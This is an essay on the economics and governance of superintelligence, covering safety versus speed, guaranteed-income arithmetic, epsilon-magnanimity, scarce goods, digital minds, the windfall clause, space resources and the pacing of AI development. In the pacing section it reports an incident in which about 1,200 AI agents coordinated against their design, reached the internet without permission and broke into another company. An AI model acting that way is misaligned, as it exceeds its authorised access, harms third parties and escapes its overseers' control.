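A high ceiling on attainable value also makes safety more valuable, because a catastrophe would deprive people of everything they could still have gained. Bostrom and colleagues want safety techniques that add little expense or delay, because a company racing its competitors may leave out a safeguard that halves its system's speed.

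"Conditional stabilisation" means being able to stop a catastrophe that countries have failed to prevent by ordinary agreement. For example, superintelligent research might discover a weapon that could kill everyone and that almost anyone could build. Somebody would then have to intervene, perhaps with worldwide surveillance, a ban on spreading the dangerous knowledge, or a single authority above all governments. The aim is conditional because these drastic measures make sense only if catastrophe would otherwise follow.

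In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) gives a reason to expect unpleasant discoveries along with good ones. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Nielsen argues that a deep enough understanding of nature can always serve both good and bad ends. For example, someone who learns how a virus avoids the immune system can use that knowledge to design a better gene therapy or a worse disease.

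"Non-turbulence" means avoiding losses from chaos and conflict while society changes quickly. Countries negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it came into force in 1994. Over those 21 years, an economy growing by 3% a year would have nearly doubled. At 30% a year, it would have grown to nearly 250 times its original size, and the treaty might have been out of date before it came into force.

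### When the aims conflict

The choice between speed and safety depends partly on timing, as in Bostrom's models of when to launch. Competition makes the choice harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI. A high ceiling on attainable value makes the race more tempting because the winner might gain so much, but it also makes losing control a greater loss, which every country would share.

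Governments could avoid part of the conflict by speeding up some kinds of AI work more than others. Chan and colleagues suggest supporting safety research and treatments for neglected diseases with tax breaks, computing time, prizes and promises to buy a successful product. The order of inventions also matters, because an AI that can design viruses is much more dangerous if it arrives before good safeguards.

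Nielsen calls for a larger "supply of safety" and compares it to protection against fire. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Most of the protection comes from building materials, alarms and regulations, because nobody has invented a match that can't burn down a house. But defence can be slower than attack even when AI helps with both. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to make a vaccine and give it to each person.

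Conditional stabilisation is the most dangerous of the four aims to get wrong. A government that could find and stop a secret weapons laboratory anywhere could also find and stop its political opponents. Chan and colleagues warn of a smaller version of this problem, in which a government uses safety rules to slow every AI company except its favourite. If a government with the power to stabilise reacted to a false alarm by freezing technology for good, it would cause a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

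Conditional stabilisation also depends on a difficult judgement, because officials would have to act before they knew whether the catastrophe was real. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to make constitutional and global decisions much faster than they do today. That would help in a real emergency, but it would leave less time to object to a false one.

### Six doublings

The case for sharing starts with Bostrom and colleagues' guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, mentioned earlier. In 2017 there were about 7.6 billion people, so paying it would cost

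7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion

For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to be 20 times that amount, or about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in local prices. It would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times.

The next table repeats the calculation with rounded figures for 2026, using a population of about 8.3 billion and world output of roughly $120 trillion, or $210 trillion after the price adjustment. The last column also adjusts for US inflation, because it now takes about $54,000 to buy what $40,000 bought in 2017.

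| | 2017 | 2026, $40,000 each | 2026, $54,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $304 trillion | $332 trillion | $448 trillion |
| Output at which this is 5% | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion | $9.0 quadrillion |
| Growth needed, market rates | 75-fold | 55-fold | 75-fold |
| Growth needed, adjusted for prices | 48-fold | 32-fold | 43-fold |
| Doublings needed | 5.6 to 6.2 | 5.0 to 5.8 | 5.4 to 6.2 |

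Nine years of growth have barely brought the goal closer once we account for inflation and the larger population. Six doublings would take about 140 years at 3% annual growth and 16 years at 30%.

The same 5% share would pay each person only about $720 a year today. That would be a large rise for someone living on $3 a day, but not enough for anyone to retire on. Bostrom and colleagues think the case for a guaranteed income would become much stronger after superintelligence, because the income would buy far more and take a smaller share of the economy. People might also stop working, which would be a serious problem today but would matter little if machines did the work.

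### The first tenth of a per cent

Bostrom and colleagues use "epsilon-magnanimity" to mean devoting a tiny share of vast resources to many values that take little to satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes. Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small number. The term covers incomes for everybody, and could also cover projects such as preserving historic buildings or reducing wild animal suffering.

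In their example, a state becomes so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Giving 0.1% rather than nothing would then matter enormously, but giving 10% rather than 0.1% might matter much less. Whether it does depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose each recipient has $3,000 a year of their own, and every 0.1% the state gives adds $40,000 to that income. The table uses two of the value functions from earlier and measures logarithmic value in doublings of income.

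| Share given | Income per recipient | Logarithmic value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | $43,000 | 3.8 | 0.93 |
| 1% | $403,000 | 7.1 | 0.993 |
| 10% | $4 million | 10.4 | 0.999 |

Under the bounded function, giving the first 0.1% achieves 93% of what giving could achieve. But under the logarithmic function, increasing giving from 0.1% to 10% adds more than the first 0.1% did, unless the recipients start with less than about $400 a year. The claim is therefore strongest for needs that people can fully meet, such as enough food or protection from malaria.

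For such needs, it matters more that generosity is reliable than that it is large. A guaranteed 0.1% is better on the bounded function than an even chance of 10% or nothing, although the gamble yields fifty times as much on average. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that preventing a future with no altruism might matter more than raising the average amount of it. They suggest keeping power spread among many people with different values or, if one person or group ends up in charge, making sure that person or group is at least slightly generous.

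Great wealth can also make a weak concern decisive, as it did for the woman who cared slightly about other people's lives. A planner who cares mostly about cheap meat but a little about animals might allow factory farming in a poor country and restrict it in a rich one. Greater wealth won't lead her to restrict it for the animals' sake if she doesn't care about them at all.

Giving doesn't happen automatically, even when it costs the giver little. Rich countries gave about half a per cent of their national income as foreign aid in the early 1960s and about a third of a per cent in recent years, although they are now far richer. This is some evidence that giving rarely falls to zero, but also a reason to get written promises before the money arrives.

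### A share of the risk, a share of the gain

Fairness is another reason to share the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company elsewhere builds superintelligence and loses control of it, she will die too, so she should get a reasonable part of the benefits if it goes well. They generalise this as the Risk Compensation Principle, which asks policymakers to consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. The principle matters most when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, for example because they would be dead.

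Jones estimates that Americans would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. If a launch carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, compensating 8.3 billion people at that rate would cost $830 trillion, almost seven years of present world output. In the rich economy of the income example, the guaranteed income would cover that amount in under two years. Compensation this large is realistic only as a promise to pay out of later gains.

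Such a promise has value before the outcome is known, as a lottery ticket does, but people who die in a failed launch would receive nothing. It also doesn't replace consent. If a neighbour stored explosives in his garage, sending you a cheque would not make up for failing to ask you. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for every risk they create, without rewarding them for the benefits, would discourage useful experiments.

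Self-interest also favors sharing the gains while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Most people would rather be sure of a comfortable life than take a small chance of owning a galaxy, so an agreement to share is like insurance. It has to come early, because a clear winner would have little reason to join.

### What stays scarce

Kop (2022) wrote in *Abundance and Equality* that a technology-driven post-scarcity society "is upon us". The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal takes the opposite position in *The Mirage of Abundance: Why AI Cannot End Scarcity and Implications for AI Risk*. According to his University of Bergen page, he studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, housing in cities, attractive jobs and high status. The economist Fred Hirsch called some of these "positional goods", because how much a person benefits from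 them depends on having more than others.

How income is shared affects who gets goods in fixed supply, such as houses on a beach with room for only a hundred. If everyone's income rises 75-fold, the price of the houses rises too, but their number doesn't. Suppose most people live on a guaranteed income that takes 5% of world output, and a few owners have the other 95%. If everyone spends the same share of income on beach houses, the owners get about 95 of the hundred. If the guaranteed income took only 0.1% of output, the owners would get practically all of them.

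For goods like these, raising the recipients' share from 0.1% to 10% matters far more than raising it from nothing to 0.1%. Tyssedal's examples therefore show a limit of epsilon-magnanimity, which can make everyone well fed and healthy but can't give everyone a good chance at scarce goods. The examples don't refute it, because Bostrom and colleagues apply it only to values that limited resources can satisfy. Governments can share some scarce goods without selling them, by making the beach a public park or drawing lots for the houses. Status is harder to share, but a society can have many kinds of it, so someone admired as the best cook in the village may not mind that someone else owns the beach.

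Some scarcity comes from law and custom. In *post scarcity is bullshit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that prices depend more on social structure than on how much people could produce. The example is software and films, which anyone can copy without limit. Prisoners and people under hostile regimes might get no legal access to abundance. Another participant replies that many such groups would have been left to starve a century ago, so some of the gains have reached them. Both points support a written guarantee, since past progress spread widely but not always quickly.

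Human attention could also stay scarce, which might help workers. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a future in which machines can make everything people make but human work doesn't disappear. The version published by MIT FutureTech gives the example of Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer workers. The company decided this was a mistake and is hiring more baristas, partly because customers like handwritten notes on their cups.

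Scarcity matters for peace as well as for fairness. Big Think reports that Bostrom expects future plenty to remove the need for conflict over scarce resources. It introduces his view with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which two groups of boys competed for limited food and ended up fighting. More food would have removed part of the reason to fight, but the boys also competed for a trophy that only one team could win. Rendall and colleagues note that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and cite Tyssedal for the opposing view, but they add that countries have long gone to war over shifts in power. Military strength is a positional good, because two rivals can both become richer but can't both be stronger than the other.

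### When people can be copied

The income example assumes that the number of people stays about the same. If population and output both doubled six times, average income would not rise. Human populations take decades to double, but a digital mind might be able to copy itself in minutes. A state that promised every new mind $40,000 a year would soon go bankrupt, and without that promise, competition could push incomes down to the cost of running a mind.

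Bostrom and colleagues think that societies with digital minds would probably have to limit reproduction. They suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money to support it. At a 5% annual return, an endowment of $800,000 would provide $40,000 a year, though a digital mind might live well on much less. The state could also let people create some minds without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

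Voting raises a similar problem. If every digital person had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by making a billion copies of a loyal supporter. A country could deny some people equal votes, restrict copying, or let money decide elections. One suggestion is for parents and copies to share the original vote, which would keep each family's influence constant. This would stop the candidate, but the weight of a person's vote would then depend on how many relatives they had.

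### Promises and public shares

The best-known plan for sharing an AI company's profits is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues. A company that signs the clause promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large compared with world output. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

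Under this schedule, a company whose profits reached 2% of today's world output, or $2.4 trillion a year, would give away about $250 billion, which is roughly a tenth of its profits, or $30 for each person on Earth. A single company would need profits of more than 16% of world output to pay for an income that costs 5% of world output.

Shareholders are most likely to agree to the clause while such profits are unlikely, because signing it then costs almost nothing. But a company that earned a sixth of the world's output might be powerful enough to ignore a court. The clause would also raise little money if competition kept profits low. Customers would gain from low prices instead, but people with no income still could not buy much.

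Public ownership would give the public a share of a company's gains even if the company did not volunteer one. If machines replaced most workers, taxes on wages would bring in less, and inequality would tend to rise because income from capital is less evenly distributed than wages. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a public fund. A similar tax on private land would add to the fund. He estimated that within ten years it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a universal basic income, and would treat AI as a commons.

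If AI companies' profits came to 20% of world output, public ownership of a quarter of those companies would cover the guaranteed income. But a national fund would do nothing for the girl in Azerbaijan. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982, but it doesn't pay people in other states. A government that owned a quarter of an AI company would also lose money whenever it made the company slow down for safety.

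### Who owns the asteroids?

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, requires them to use space for the benefit of all countries, and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. It leaves unclear whether a company may keep what it mines. A 2015 American law lets citizens own resources they extract from space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than fifty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles under which extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The 1979 Moon Agreement calls for an international system to share the benefits, but no major space power has joined it.

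A rule that lets miners keep what they dig up works well enough for a few tonnes of moon rock, but it could be disastrous on Mercury. The first company to start digging there might end up with most of the Sun's energy without claiming any territory. Countries could instead require international approval for self-replicating mines, or auction the right to build them and share the proceeds.

A small guaranteed share would also be worth most in space. The fastest probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could reach about four billion galaxies. If a treaty reserved 0.1% of them for everyone alive today in equal shares, each person would get about 25 million stars. Countries could promise this now and give up almost nothing. But a badly written treaty might last as long as the settlements did, so the treaty would need a way to correct mistakes.

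### Prohibition, pacing and the race

People on every side of the debate accept that AI could bring large benefits. They disagree about which benefits need superintelligence, and how long those can wait. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement begins by accepting that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

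This position is attractive if narrower tools could deliver most of the medical gains. If Bostrom is right that AI short of full general intelligence would not lower death rates quickly, many people would die because of a long ban. The demand for public support also resembles Haggstrom's demand for consent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. He had predicted a century of medical progress in a decade, so he can't be calling for restraint because he thinks AI has little to offer. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators alone wouldn't stop the two companies from racing each other.

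Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now to pace automated AI research, and to do so as evidence arrives. They think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, and that policymakers should weigh the harm of delaying them, among other things. In a recent accident that illustrates the risks, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests began to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

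Others give most weight to the harm from delay. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He counts deaths from delayed cures but not those a rushed system might cause, whereas Bostrom's timing models include both. Other arguments for speed are mainly about rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. They reply that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so the US could create the competitor it fears by racing.

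On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Those measures could help with safety, but they don't set a pace for development or give anybody a share of the profits.

### Policy for effects people can already see

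O'Neill and colleagues would start from existing problems, such as badly paid data workers in poorer countries, electronic waste, and data centres that use large amounts of water and electricity. They cite a review in which about half the studies expected AI to improve wellbeing and half expected it to do harm. In their view, AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would be trained to pursue growth too. They would aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits, and cap resource use so that efficiency gains don't simply lead to more production.

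Policymakers have good reason to give priority to AI's present effects. Officials can measure a data centre's water use and find out next year whether a rule reduced it, but they can't test a policy for dividing galaxies. If even a tiny chance of an enormous future could outweigh any present harm, companies could cite that chance to excuse almost anything they do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, think society has time to learn from experience.

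Many preparations make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* argues that sudden disruption is plausible enough for governments to prepare, though it doesn't predict mass unemployment. A good system for supporting displaced office workers in 2028 would also reduce disruption if superintelligence arrived later. A windfall clause takes nothing from a company whose profits stay ordinary, so people who think superintelligence will never arrive have little reason to oppose it.

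Epsilon-magnanimity, like the post-growth idea of enough for all, puts a secure minimum for everyone ahead of the largest possible total. To reach that minimum, O'Neill and colleagues would redistribute what rich countries already produce, while the income example depends on output first growing about 50-fold.

The two views conflict most directly over policies with immediate downsides. A strict cap on electricity for data centres would protect the local grid and the climate, but it might also delay a treatment for ageing by years. The weight that delay deserves depends on how likely such a treatment is and how much developing it requires computing power. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research is now automated and how fast their systems are improving. Those figures would help officials concerned with water and electricity as well as those concerned with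 space settlement, because both need to know how soon demand for computing will rise.
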